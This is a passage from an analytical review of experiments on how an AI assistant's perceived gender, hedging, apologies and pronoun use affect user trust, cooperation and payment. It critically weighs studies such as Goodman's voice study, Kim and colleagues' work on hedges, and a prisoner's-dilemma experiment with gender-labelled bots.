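Misplaced trust is more serious with health advice, because people may stay at home when they need a doctor. In a doctoral dissertation at North Carolina State University, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, Goodman (2024) studied 150 Americans, about half aged 18 to 29 and half 65 or over. They read descriptions of patients' symptoms, each with three possible diagnoses. A synthetic voice then picked one diagnosis and recommended immediate care, an appointment or treatment at home.

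Each participant heard a male voice and a female voice, each in a younger and an older version. Every recommendation used the same sentence pattern, so differences in tone or politeness could not affect the results. After each recommendation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow it. After six recommendations from a voice, they rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire about its competence, benevolence and the risk of using it.

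Goodman expected people to trust female voices more, partly because they are used to Siri and Alexa. Instead, the younger male voice scored highest, at 3.29, and the younger female voice scored 3.19. Among the older voices, the female voice scored slightly higher, at 3.24 against 3.18. Averaged over both ages, the male voices led by 0.02 points. The choice of voice accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust.

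Even that small effect may not come from the voices. Goodman gave each voice its own set of six medical cases, the same for every participant. The sets contained equal numbers of urgent and minor recommendations, but one set could still have had more convincing diagnoses than another. Rotating the cases among the voices would have removed this problem.

The intention to follow the advice also depended little on the voice's gender, averaging 5.78 for male voices and 5.72 for female ones. Older participants were much more willing than younger ones to follow the advice, with an average of 6.07 against 5.40. The kind of advice affected their intention far more than the voice's gender did, with averages of 6.37 for immediate care and 5.59 for treatment at home.

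At least 91% of people identified each voice's gender as Goodman intended, so unrecognised cues can't explain the weak effect. But Goodman asked only for the gender category, not how feminine or masculine each voice sounded. The task's gender association is also ambiguous, because diagnosis may suggest a male doctor to some people, while advice to rest at home may suggest a nurse or a mother. As with Pia and Tom, everyone had the same kind of task, so the study couldn't show whether a mismatch reduces trust.

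### Experiments that did vary the task

*Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, a conference paper from August 2026, is harder to reconcile with Videira and DeAndrea. In its first experiment, participants made decisions with a partner presented as a man, a woman, a male AI or a female AI. They accepted less influence from women than from men, but the AI's gender made no difference. It also made no difference on either of the two types of task in the second experiment.

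The comparison with human partners shows that the first experiment could detect a gender bias when there was one. The lack of a bias against female AI is therefore more informative than it would be in a study with no human partners.

The two papers measured different things. Credibility is an opinion about an assistant, while influence is what people do with its advice. Someone may think a feminine assistant is a poor judge of engines but still accept its answer because they have no better one. In Goodman's study, trust and the intention to follow advice correlated at 0.48, so differences in trust accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in intention. A moderate loss of credibility could therefore leave behaviour almost unchanged.

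But measurement can't be the whole explanation, because *Sexism Toward Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Turel and Marx, 2026) found bias in how people judged an AI's abilities and in the tasks they delegated to it. Its seven studies had 1,879 participants in total. The bias appeared on feminine, masculine and neutral tasks, and star ratings of the AI's performance did not always remove it. Delegation may be more sensitive to small preferences than advice is, because a manager choosing between two assistants can act on a slight preference, while someone with a single adviser has no alternative.

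Sample size may account for some of the other disagreements. Suppose a masculine task lowers a feminine assistant's credibility by 0.4 standard deviations and leaves a masculine assistant's unchanged. If each person judges one assistant on one task, researchers need about 200 people in each of the four groups, or 800 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that the task affects the two assistants differently. Detecting the drop for the feminine assistant alone would take only about 100 people per group. A smaller experiment could easily find a mismatch effect for feminine assistants and none for masculine ones without showing that the two effects differ.

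### Fit with the user

An assistant's perceived gender can also match or differ from its user's. Turel and Marx attribute the bias they found to traditional gender roles and *homophily*, a preference for working with one's own sex. The effects of homophily can cancel out in an average. If women trust a female assistant 0.3 points more than a male one, and men trust a male assistant more by the same amount, a sample with equal numbers of women and men will show no average difference.

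In *Designed to Please*, an undergraduate thesis, Feuer (2026) had people interact once, briefly, with a voice assistant. Both men and women had more affective (emotional) trust in an assistant of their own gender. Men also rated a male assistant higher on cognitive trust, which is confidence in its ability and reliability. The only overall effect of the assistant's gender was that people found the male one warmer, the reverse of the usual stereotype.

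Goodman's results give less support to homophily. Participants did not reliably trust a voice more when it matched their own gender and age, but they did when they felt similar to it. That feeling may have little to do with gender, and it may result from trust as much as cause it. Wang, Claudy and Yan (2024), in *Collaborating with AI in Brainstorming*, also found that perceived similarity helped explain how gender cues affected the ideas users selected. Users selected about as many ideas with a male agent as with a female one.

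Brünker and colleagues found no sign that people trusted Pia or Tom more when the assistant's gender matched their own. Their sample was probably too small to rule out such an effect, since splitting each group into men and women left some comparisons with only a few dozen people. Homophily, the tendency to favor people like oneself, is therefore a plausible reason for some of the null results, but it doesn't explain why a feminine assistant's credibility would depend on the task.

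### Names, faces and voices compared with wording

The table shows how the main studies differ.

| Study | Sign of gender | Did the task vary? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videira and DeAndrea | female or male presentation | yes | competence, trustworthiness, goodwill | task mattered for very feminine assistants |
| Brünker and colleagues | name and voice | no | trust | no difference between female and male |
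| Goodman | voice | no | trust, intention to follow advice | no consistent gender difference |
| *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?* | female or male presentation | in the second experiment | influence accepted | no difference between female and male AI |
| Turel and Marx | several cues, including faces | yes | judged ability, delegation | bias on all types of task |
| Feuer | voice | no | warmth, trust | more trust in one's own gender |

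The fixed task is enough to explain why the findings of Brünker and colleagues and Goodman differ from those of Videira and DeAndrea. Differences in measurement only partly explain why *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?* conflicts with the two papers that found bias. For now, the mismatch plausibly affects people's opinions of very feminine assistants, but its effect on what people do is much less certain.

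These studies are less informative about wording. In Goodman's experiment and in Pia and Tom's, names or voices signalled gender, which usefully separates it from what the assistant says. Turel and Marx theorize that masculine- or feminine-sounding responses can also trigger sexism. They found that removing cues such as faces did not always reduce the bias, so designers can't assume that a faceless chatbot avoids it.

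Wording is usually a weaker gender cue than a voice. Nearly everyone recognised Goodman's female voices as female, while many of Fadaei and colleagues' participants saw little femininity even in models told to write in a very feminine way. An ordinary chatbot that apologises now and then will seldom seem feminine enough for a mismatch to reduce its credibility much. The risk is greater for people who give their assistant a woman's name and an affectionate manner, then ask it about a stereotypically masculine subject such as gearboxes.

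## Apologies, hedges and first-person speech: what they do to trust

A name or voice can signal gender without changing what an assistant tells the user, but a hedge also expresses doubt. If a hedge lowers trust only because it sounds feminine, the drop in trust is gender bias, and a company could remove the hedge without losing anything useful. But if users trust the assistant less because of the doubt, removing the hedge hides something they need to know.

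### Separating femininity from doubt

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving people the same answers, with and without hedges, from assistants named Anna and Tom and from one with no name. If people respond only to the stated doubt, hedges should lower trust equally in all three. If they respond only to perceived gender, hedges should lower trust mainly in the nameless assistant, because the other two have names that already indicate a gender. In that case, people should also trust Anna less than Tom even when the answers contain no hedges.

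People may also take doubt more seriously when they think a woman is expressing it, so the hedge would lower trust in Anna more than in Tom. Research on speech gives some reason to expect this, as it suggests that listeners are more sensitive to rising intonation, a common sign of low confidence, when the speaker is a woman.

The experimenter should also measure perceived gender, to see how much of the hedge's effect on trust it could explain. Suppose a hedge makes the nameless assistant seem 0.4 points more feminine on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of femininity lowers trust by 0.1 points when the wording stays the same. The hedge then lowers trust by 0.04 points by making the assistant seem more feminine. If the hedge lowers trust by 0.3 points in total, the other 0.26 must have another cause, most likely the doubt it expresses. The topic should be stereotypically masculine,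 such as car repair, since Videira and DeAndrea found that very feminine assistants lost credibility only on such topics.

No published experiment on AI assistants seems to have used this design. The nearest is a master's thesis by Polatoğlu (2019), *Gender and Style Effects in Voice Assistants*, in which 93 people booked a restaurant table with an assistant that had a male or female voice and either assertive or affiliative (supportive and agreeable) wording. Neither voice nor wording significantly affected trustworthiness, and wording did not significantly change how masculine the assistant seemed. But affiliative wording is friendly rather than doubtful, and a sample this size could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants also picked their own assistant by clicking one of four buttons, so the groups were not strictly random.

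Economists have run a similar experiment with human advisers. About 1,000 people played a difficult online game with advice from a male or female leader, in either more assertive or less assertive wording. They responded about equally to men and women, although many guessed afterwards that the researchers would find discrimination.

Another approach is to write hedges that convey a way of talking, not a lack of knowledge. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tries this with "I think" and "perhaps" in a test of language models that evaluate job applicants. That reading is hard to guarantee, because a reader can always take "perhaps" literally. And since the judges are language models, the test can't show how people respond.

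### What people do with a hedged answer

Studies that leave gender out offer better evidence on how hedges affect trust. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 404 Americans answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. A fictional search engine, "AI System A", gave them answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong.

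In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw general hedges, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A third saw no hedges, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could look things up online. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

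| Group | Final answer agreed with the AI's | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% | not asked |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, general hedges | 77.6% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

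First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by almost nine percentage points, with nearly all of the gain on questions the AI got wrong. Participants reported searching the internet more often when an answer contained such a hedge. People without the AI were still the most accurate, because the AI was wrong half the time and 93% of this group searched the internet themselves.

Random hedging would work less well with a more accurate assistant. When Kim and colleagues compared individual answers in the group with general hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 15 points if the AI was wrong and lowered it by 12 points if the AI was right. By those figures, hedging an answer helps only if the answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. The estimates are rough, so the threshold is uncertain, but an assistant that is usually right could make its users less accurate by hedging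 every answer.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than general ones, but the evidence for this is thin. Only first-person hedges significantly affected agreement and accuracy, but the two kinds did not differ significantly on either measure. They did differ in how willing people were to use the system (2.91 against 3.36).

Perceived femininity could explain this difference, because "I'm not sure" sounds more like a tentative person than "It's unclear" does, although both express doubt. Another possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" suggests a weak system, while "It's unclear" suggests a hard question. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed its limitations, compared with 7% of the other group. People may reasonably avoid a system that seems to know too little, whatever gender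 they attribute to it.

Kim and colleagues did not measure perceived gender, but they did ask how human-like the system seemed. Hedges made no significant difference to the answers, which gives little support to the idea that people were reacting to the system as if it were a tentative woman. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." A single "he" is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from, but counting the pronouns in each group's comments would be a simple first test of whether hedges changed the system's perceived gender.

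People also distinguish between degrees of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), another early study, measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% with "I'm sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The overall pattern fits people taking hedges at face value. A gender stereotype would produce the same ranking only if it matched the stated certainty very closely.

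### An assistant that calls itself "I"

An assistant can use the first person without expressing doubt. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) tested first-person wording on 2,165 American adults, who put 20 set questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and the rest of the wording was the same. Half of the conditions used only text, while the others added a synthetic voice that read the answer aloud.

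In Cohn and colleagues' study, using "I" did not make the system seem more human or more trustworthy overall. People rated its answers about medications as more accurate when it used "I", but its answers about careers as less accurate. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may make a detailed answer about drugs sound expert and an answer about careers sound like someone's opinion. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results. The manipulation was also weak, because "I" appeared in a stock opening that people could soon have learned to skip.

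Using "I" also made the medication answers seem less risky, but participants rated how risky it would be if the system got the information wrong. That rating is mostly about the stakes, and someone who thinks a mistake about drugs would be dangerous may still trust the answer.

Adding the voice had a clearer effect. It made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate, though the information was the same. The experiment had no male voice for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of speech from the effect of a female voice. If the female voice did lower perceived accuracy, speech itself raised it by more.

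The result for "I" may surprise designers who avoid the word to keep an assistant from seeming like a person. In the British survey by Enock and Margetts, 81% of regular users called their interactions with chatbots slightly or moderately human-like. Changing one pronoun probably does little when the rest of the reply still reads like conversation. The choice of pronoun matters more in languages such as Japanese, where the word for "I" can be gendered.

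### Apologising or paying for a mistake

Apologies raise the same problem as hedges, because apologizing for a mistake also admits it. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (Mahmood and Huang, 2023) compared apologizing for the assistant's mistakes with offering money. In this early experiment, 21 women and 19 men placed shopping orders through a mock smart speaker that an experimenter secretly controlled from behind a partition.

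Each person used six assistants with neutral names such as Cloud and Dot. The assistants combined three voices (feminine, masculine and one meant to be ambiguous) with two ways of making up for an error. Each assistant misheard one item on the list, such as hearing "flour" as "flower", and corrected it at the second attempt. It then either apologised and explained that it had confused two similar items, or offered a $10 credit.

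People were more satisfied with how the assistant handled the error when it paid them (4.47 against 4.22), but they found it warmer when it apologised (3.98 against 3.80). The effect on perceived competence is unclear because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, assistants that paid seemed more competent, but the table shows a higher score for apologies and appears to repeat the figures for warmth.

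Mahmood and Huang had expected feminine voices to benefit more from apologising and masculine ones from paying. The ratings did not support this, as the effect of an apology on satisfaction, warmth and competence did not depend significantly on the voice. The feminine voice also seemed slightly more competent than the masculine one (4.00 against 3.83), the reverse of the traditional stereotype. Mahmood and Huang suggest that people may see helping with shopping as women's work, which would fit the idea that credibility depends on the task.

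This study comes close to the design needed to test hedges, because the researchers varied apology and voice separately and asked how masculine or feminine each assistant sounded. Apologising did not make the assistants sound significantly more feminine, so the extra warmth probably came from the apology itself. But there was little room for change, since the feminine voice averaged 1.14 and the masculine one 4.89 on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). An apology could still change the perceived gender of a text-only chatbot.

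#### How men and women behaved

When the assistant made its mistake, men talked over it in 19.8% of trials and women in 9.6%. Mahmood and Huang describe this as biased behaviour by men, but the assistant's voice made no significant difference, so the result is evidence that men interrupted assistants more than women did, not that they interrupted feminine ones in particular. Men's other interruptions were about half as common when the assistant apologised as when it paid compensation. Mahmood and Huang suggest that cutting off an apology may seem rude.

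The paper's abstract also states that men preferred apologetic feminine assistants to apologetic masculine ones. This claim rests on counts of smiles, laughs, nods, frowns and similar reactions. Men averaged 1.47 of these with the apologetic feminine assistants and 0.61 with the apologetic masculine ones. Because a frown counted the same as a smile, the totals can show that someone was more expressive, but not what they preferred. With only 19 men, a few very expressive people could also have produced much of the difference. The ratings show no such preference.

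The ambiguous voice was a masculine voice raised by two semitones. It still sounded fairly masculine, with an average rating of 3.93 where 3 was the midpoint. Most people did not hear it as neutral, so the experiment is weak evidence about neutral voices. People found it less warm than the feminine voice, which Mahmood and Huang take as a sign that ambiguous voices could weaken the association between assistants and feminine warmth. But it was also the most robotic of the three voices, which could explain the lower warmth without any change in stereotypes.

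Mahmood and Huang measured satisfaction with an apology, but not trust. Satisfaction matters to a shop, but it doesn't show whether people would believe the assistant next time.

#### Later work on apologies

Research on customer service is mixed on whether gender changes the effect of an apology. *Untouchable them*, with 826 participants in a laboratory and a field study, found that female chatbots satisfied angry customers more than male ones. The size or direction of this advantage depended on whether the chatbot apologised or expressed appreciation. Ding, Guo and Liu propose in *The influence of an additional robot apology and robot gender* that customers forgive a human employee's mistake more readily when a female robot apologises for it. Angry customers may respond to gender differently from people doing a mock shopping task, who had little reason to be angry.

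Whether a chatbot fixes a customer's problem matters far more than its gender. In an experiment with 300 Germans, Rese and Witthohn (2025, *Recovering customer satisfaction after a chatbot service failure*) gave a chatbot a male, female or neutral name and picture, and varied whether it eventually found the right phone contract. Average satisfaction was 5.22 out of 7 when it did and 1.81 when it didn't. The male chatbot seemed less warm when it failed, but gender made no difference to warmth when the chatbot solved the problem.

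The content of the apology matters too. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (*Who's Sorry Now*, 2025) had 162 people choose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that focused on the user's feelings and one that explained the mistake. People generally preferred the explanation, but when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, they favoured the apology that acknowledged her feelings. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference.

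Ashktorab and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's gender, but their work suggests that explaining the mistake can make an apology less of a liability. A bare apology gives users a feminine cue and little else. Adding an explanation such as "I confused the two time zones" helps them judge when the assistant might fail again.

### Sounding expert and reporting doubt

Companies have reasons to make an assistant sound sure of itself. *HumT DumT* (2025) compared pairs of model responses and found that the ones people preferred were less human-like, less feminine, less warm and higher in status. The differences were small (preferred responses were about 4% less human-like), and these qualities varied together, so the result doesn't show that people disliked femininity as such. But a company that trains its assistant on such preferences will push it towards an impersonal, authoritative tone, even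 if nobody decides to make it sound less feminine.

A confident tone can do harm when the assistant is wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which confident wording raised trust even in wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people got more answers right with the AI that used first-person hedges than with the one that didn't, but they were less willing to use it. A company that chose between the two based on which one users preferred to use would pick the version that left them with fewer correct answers.

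Models have also tended to express too little doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models favored decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and an older study in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. Whether such a model hedges is a poor guide to which answers need checking.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the placement of hedges matters a great deal. When the researchers hedged exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, people accepted 34% of its errors, down from 59% without hedges, and accepted its correct turns about as often as before. No real assistant could place hedges this accurately, because it would have to know every time it was wrong.

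The researchers therefore also tested hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. Of the turns it hedged, 69% were wrong. People accepted fewer of these errors (41% instead of 57%), but their acceptance of correct turns hedged by mistake fell much further, from 87% to 49%. In 100 hedged turns, people would accept about 11 fewer errors and about 11 fewer correct answers, so the hedges would have done as much harm as good. The fall in accepted errors was not statistically significant, so the exact balance is uncertain, but hedging correct answers clearly does harm.

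A designer who wants an assistant to sound less deferential should therefore remove the tentative phrasing but still state any real doubt. The reply "Sorry about that! I think it might be line 12, so perhaps try replacing the loop?" contains an apology and several hedges. It could be replaced with "Line 12 is the likeliest cause, but I haven't run the code. If replacing the loop doesn't help, check the input file." This version has no apology and gives direct instructions, yet it is more precise about what the assistant doesn't know.

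*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) supports being precise about doubt. It found that people's reliance and checking depended on the *granularity* of the uncertainty, meaning how finely the assistant reports it. The programmer in the example needs to know that the diagnosis is uncertain, but the advice about rewriting the loop may be sound.

Doubt can also appear outside the wording. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a later study with 308 people in its main experiment, identified sources and inconsistencies in explanations as features that affect reliance. A link that contradicts the answer gives the reader a reason to doubt it without an "I think" or a "perhaps". A number such as "60% likely to be line 12" can also express doubt, but has little association with women. Comparing it with a verbal hedge that people read as equally uncertain would be another way to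 separate the two explanations. If the verbal hedge reduced trust more, tentative wording would have an effect beyond the doubt it expresses, and measuring perceived gender would show whether femininity could account for it.

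## Cooperation, pay and authority: how people treat AI labelled male or female

People have nothing at stake when they give a rating, so they may rate two assistants alike and still treat them differently. In three experiments, people had money at stake when they dealt with an AI labelled male or female. The AI was a partner in a game, an assistant they paid, or a manager that could give them a bonus. These experiments provide evidence on whether an AI's perceived gender affects how much people trust it and how they treat it.

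### Cooperating with a labelled partner

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to *defect*, which means putting their own gain first. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people in Britain play it online. The journal *iScience* published the study in 2025. Players chose "go team" (cooperate) or "go solo" (defect) and scored points that they could exchange for money:

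| | Partner goes team | Partner goes solo |
|---|---|---|
| **You go team** | 70 points each | you get less than 30, your partner gets 100 |
| **You go solo** | you get 100, your partner gets less than 30 | 30 points each |

A player earns more points by going solo, whatever the partner does. But if both go solo, each gets 30 points when they could have had 70.

Each participant played ten rounds, each with a different partner. After two warm-up rounds, they met four supposed humans and four AI bots, one of each with the label "female", "male", "non-binary/fluid" or "does not identify with any gender". The researchers told participants that the bots had learned the game by watching and playing it, and then had to choose a gender to identify with. The partners weren't real, and a computer picked their moves at random, so differences in how people treated the labels can't be due to how the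 partners played.

The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Partner's label | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 55.0% | 62.2% |
| Male | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| Non-binary | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| No gender | 48.5% | 49.0% |

People cooperated with female-labelled AI 14.7 percentage points more often than with male-labelled AI. The gap between female and male human partners was larger, at 23.1 points. Gender labels may matter less for AI than for people, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

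Bazazi and colleagues tested many of their results against 100 simulations in which they shuffled participants' choices. This method is too lenient, because running more simulations can make almost any difference statistically significant. The raw percentages are more convincing, since with 402 people playing against each label, chance would almost never produce a gap of 14.7 points.

Both sexes cooperated more with the female-labelled bots. Women cooperated with 61% of them and 44% of the male-labelled ones, while men cooperated with 48% and 36%. A preference for one's own sex may have widened the gap among women, but it can't explain why men cooperated least with male-labelled bots.

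### Exploitation or distrust

Some people defect because they expect their partner to cooperate and want the 100 points, while others defect because they expect their partner to defect and want to avoid the lowest score. To tell these apart, the researchers asked participants in each round what they thought their partner would do. They counted it as *exploitation* when participants defected but expected their partner to cooperate. When participants defected and expected their partner to defect too, the researchers mostly read this as distrust, though a selfish player who would have defected anyway could give the same answers.

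Exploitation accounted for 48.6% of defections against female-labelled partners, human or AI, but only 18.4% of those against male-labelled partners. These are shares of defections, and people defected against the two labels at different rates and for different reasons, so the gap alone doesn't show that people were much readier to take advantage of a partner they thought of as female. The paper's percentages also allow a comparison that starts from what people expected, again with human and AI partners combined.

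| Partner's label | Expected the partner to cooperate | Exploited the partner (all rounds) | Exploited the partner (when expecting cooperation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 73% | 20% | 28% |
| Male | 40% | 11% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 66% | 22% | 34% |
| No gender | 61% | 19% | 31% |

People who expected their partner to cooperate exploited female- and male-labelled partners equally often. People exploited female-labelled partners more overall because more people expected them to cooperate. The most likely explanation is a stereotype of women as cooperative, which made people both kinder to these partners and more confident that they could exploit them. The comparison is imperfect because people who expect a male-labelled partner to cooperate may be unusually trusting in general.

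Exploitation made up a larger share of defections against female-labelled AI than against any other type of partner. This may combine two separate tendencies, because exploitation also made up a larger share of defections against AI overall (40.6%) than against humans (29.5%).

The preprint's abstract states that people exploited female-labelled AI and distrusted male-labelled AI more than humans with the same labels. The claim about male-labelled AI conflicts with the preprint's own results, in which distrust was most common towards male humans. *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), a press release from LMU, the Munich university where Karpus works, describes the published finding more cautiously, reporting that people distrusted male-labelled humans and AI about equally and exploited AI more than humans only when the label was female.

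### Dividing money with Johan and Johanna

In October 2026 several news outlets reported a pay gap between AI agents. Researchers at the University of Limerick had 189 people do office tasks in virtual reality with AI assistants. The assistants were a text chatbot, a desk robot without a face, and two human-like figures called Johan and Johanna. *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that participants received real money to divide between themselves and the assistants.

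Tilo (2026) reports in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* that participants gave an AI agent named Johanna 10.25% less than one named Johan, although all the agents ran on the same language model. If Johan received €4.00, for example, Johanna would receive about €3.59. Both women and men paid Johanna less.

Participants' trust in the male and female agents did not differ significantly, and neither did the credit they gave them for the work. Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) wrongly says that people tended to trust the male agents more. The researchers, as quoted by Tilo, found "no significant differences in trust and credit". A survey that asked only about trust or preferences would probably have missed the difference in treatment, since participants also said in interviews that they had no preference for male or female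 attributes.

However, participants also found Johanna less human-like than Johan. They paid both figures more than the desk robot, so they may have paid more to whatever seemed more human. In that case, a stiffer face or a flatter voice could have lowered Johanna's pay regardless of gender. The study used only one male and one female figure, and ruling this out would take several of each, matched for how human they seem.

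An earlier interview study suggests why the figures might matter. In *When AI Gets Personal*, van Zelderen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 20 employees in Switzerland brainstorm in a virtual office with a chatbot, a desk robot, and human-like agents also called Johan and Johanna. Some participants were disappointed that the human-like agents did not make eye contact or gesture, and one said Johanna gave off an "I don't care" vibe. If the Limerick researchers used the same figures, small differences in animation could have affected the pay. Alternatively, people may have judged the same blank expression more harshly on a female face because they expect women to be warm, which would be a gender bias even though it would work through how human the figure seemed.

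The word "pay" also makes the task sound more like setting wages than it was. Employers pay wages partly to keep workers, whereas these participants were splitting a sum with a machine that could neither refuse nor quit. Economists call this kind of task a *dictator game*, and it measures generosity or a sense of fairness. Tilo compares the result with women's average earnings worldwide, which are about 18% below men's. That gap partly reflects differences in jobs and working hours, so it is a poor comparison for two assistants that did the same work.

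### An AI manager that hands out a bonus

Gender may matter more when the AI has authority, because the surviving stereotype of men as more decisive could count against a female boss.

Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 American adults into teams of three. Each person first had two minutes to solve a picture puzzle by picking out a robber from five cartoon suspects. The team then discussed the puzzle by text chat and agreed on an answer. Before the discussion, the researchers introduced a human or AI manager as male, female or of unspecified gender. The manager would supposedly award £0.50 to the best player, judged on problem-solving and communication.

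Again there was no real manager, and the software chose the winner at random. Good players were therefore no more likely to win under one manager than another, so any consistent difference in how people judged the managers had to come from the labels and pictures, or from chance.

Participants rated managers from 0 to 10 for trustworthiness, competence, fairness and how willing they would be to work with a similar one. Before the game, when they rated managers in general, the averages were around 7 and gender made little difference. Afterwards, the ratings depended heavily on who had won:

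- **Winners** raised their ratings of every kind of manager, and rated male managers highest. Women gave their best ratings to the male AI, especially for fairness, while men favoured the male human. Both gave the lowest ratings to the female human.
- **Losers** generally lowered their ratings, and the female AI lost most among both women and men. Differences between managers were statistically significant on all four ratings among men, but not among women.

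Cui and Yasseri conclude that people penalise female managers, particularly female AI, for bad news. The pattern fits this, but small groups weaken the evidence. Each of the six managers had about 93 of the 556 people, with about 31 winners and 62 losers. The researchers then analysed women and men separately, so many averages rest on about 30 losers or 15 winners. With two groups of 30, a study is likely to detect a difference only if it is large, about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Teammates had also talked to one another, so their ratings were not fully independent.

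Another problem is that the main statistical model compares each group with people who won under a male human manager. People who lost under a female AI differ from that group in outcome, manager's gender and type of manager, so their lower ratings mostly show that people give lower ratings when they lose. Isolating the effect of the AI's gender requires comparing people who lost under a female AI with people who lost under a male one. The fall in ratings was statistically significant for the female AI and not for the male AI, but that doesn't establish that the two falls differed.

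Participants who lost under an AI manager of unspecified gender gave significantly lower ratings than the comparison group, as did those who lost under the female AI. These results give little support to Cui and Yasseri's recommendation to explore gender-neutral cues, or to their suggestion that policymakers consider gender-neutral AI, since people seem to have resented losing under a neutral AI as well.

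People who thought they had contributed more than their teammates and still lost rated both human and AI managers lower. Among women, this effect was stronger for human managers, perhaps because they expected a person to notice their work. A company that uses software to award bonuses would probably improve staff morale more by explaining the decisions than by choosing the right name for the software.

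### Lower pay for an AI and harm to people

An AI agent has no use for money, so paying it less does not wrong it. Participants in the Limerick study kept whatever they did not give to Johanna, and no woman lost anything. Nobody suffers when a player cheats a bot whose moves are random, either. Anyone who argues that the behaviour is harmful has to identify a person who is worse off.

The experiments are better evidence of the biases people bring to an AI than of how the AI affects people. They show that a gender label, alone or with a face and a voice, can elicit a bias, but participants may have already had that bias and left with it unchanged. None of the three studies measured how participants treated real women afterwards.

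These results are also an imperfect guide to how the same people treat women. The Limerick study had no human assistants for comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more with partners they took to be women and treated men worst, which is hard to reconcile with reading the exploitation of female-labelled AI as hostility to women.

People could still be harmed in several ways, most directly through mistaken identity. Customers who chat with "Johanna" from a help desk may not know whether Johanna is a program or a woman, and they could mistreat a woman because they take her for a bot and think they are doing no harm.

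Companies could also use such findings in ways that reinforce stereotypes. Bazazi and colleagues expect these biases to influence design, because designers want people to engage with and trust their systems. If people cooperate more with AI labelled female and resent AI labelled male less, a company might give its assistants women's names and its automated managers men's names. Both choices could make commercial sense, but together they would present women as helpers and men as bosses.

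The remaining possibility is that habits formed with bots carry over to people. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports that interacting with a simple bot can affect how people treat one another. It did not examine gendered bots, so it does not show whether cheating a "female" bot makes someone more willing to cheat women.

### From a stated gender to an inferred one

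All three studies made the AI's gender explicit. Players saw the word "female" or "male" throughout the round, Johan and Johanna had names, bodies and voices, and the researchers introduced each gendered manager as male or female. A text chatbot that apologises a lot gives its user much less information about gender. None of the studies tested whether their results also apply when people infer an AI's gender from its wording.

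Gendered wording would probably have a smaller effect than a label, because it convinces fewer people. Suppose a chatbot's new style leads 15 in 100 users to see it as female instead of male, and they then treat it exactly as participants treated the labelled bots. Cooperation would rise by 15% of the 14.7-point gap, or about 2.2 points. Researchers would need about 8,000 people for each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, so an experiment with 402 people would usually fail to detect it.

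The effect on people who do perceive a gender may also be larger than the effect of a label. Labels are easy to notice, and players in the prisoner's dilemma saw eight of them in a row, so many must have guessed what the study was about, and some may have corrected for their own bias. Someone who vaguely pictures a woman while reading a chatbot's reply has no label to alert them to that bias. People who readily infer a gender from a few words may also hold stronger stereotypes than those who don't, whereas a label is shown to both groups.

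Wording can affect cooperation directly, not only through the gender it implies, just as hedges can affect trust. A bot that writes "Sorry, I hope we can both do well out of this" may seem feminine, but its message also suggests that it will cooperate, which a "female" label beside an icon does not.

The results for neutral labels also may not extend to most chatbots. Participants cooperated with 48.5% of the bots labelled as having no gender and only 40.3% of the male-labelled ones. These rates should be similar if people assume by default that an AI is male, but the statement that the bots had no gender may have blocked that assumption. Most chatbots come without such a statement, so users are free to assume a gender. The result suggests that telling people an assistant has no gender may work better than not mentioning gender, but a study would need to compare the two directly.

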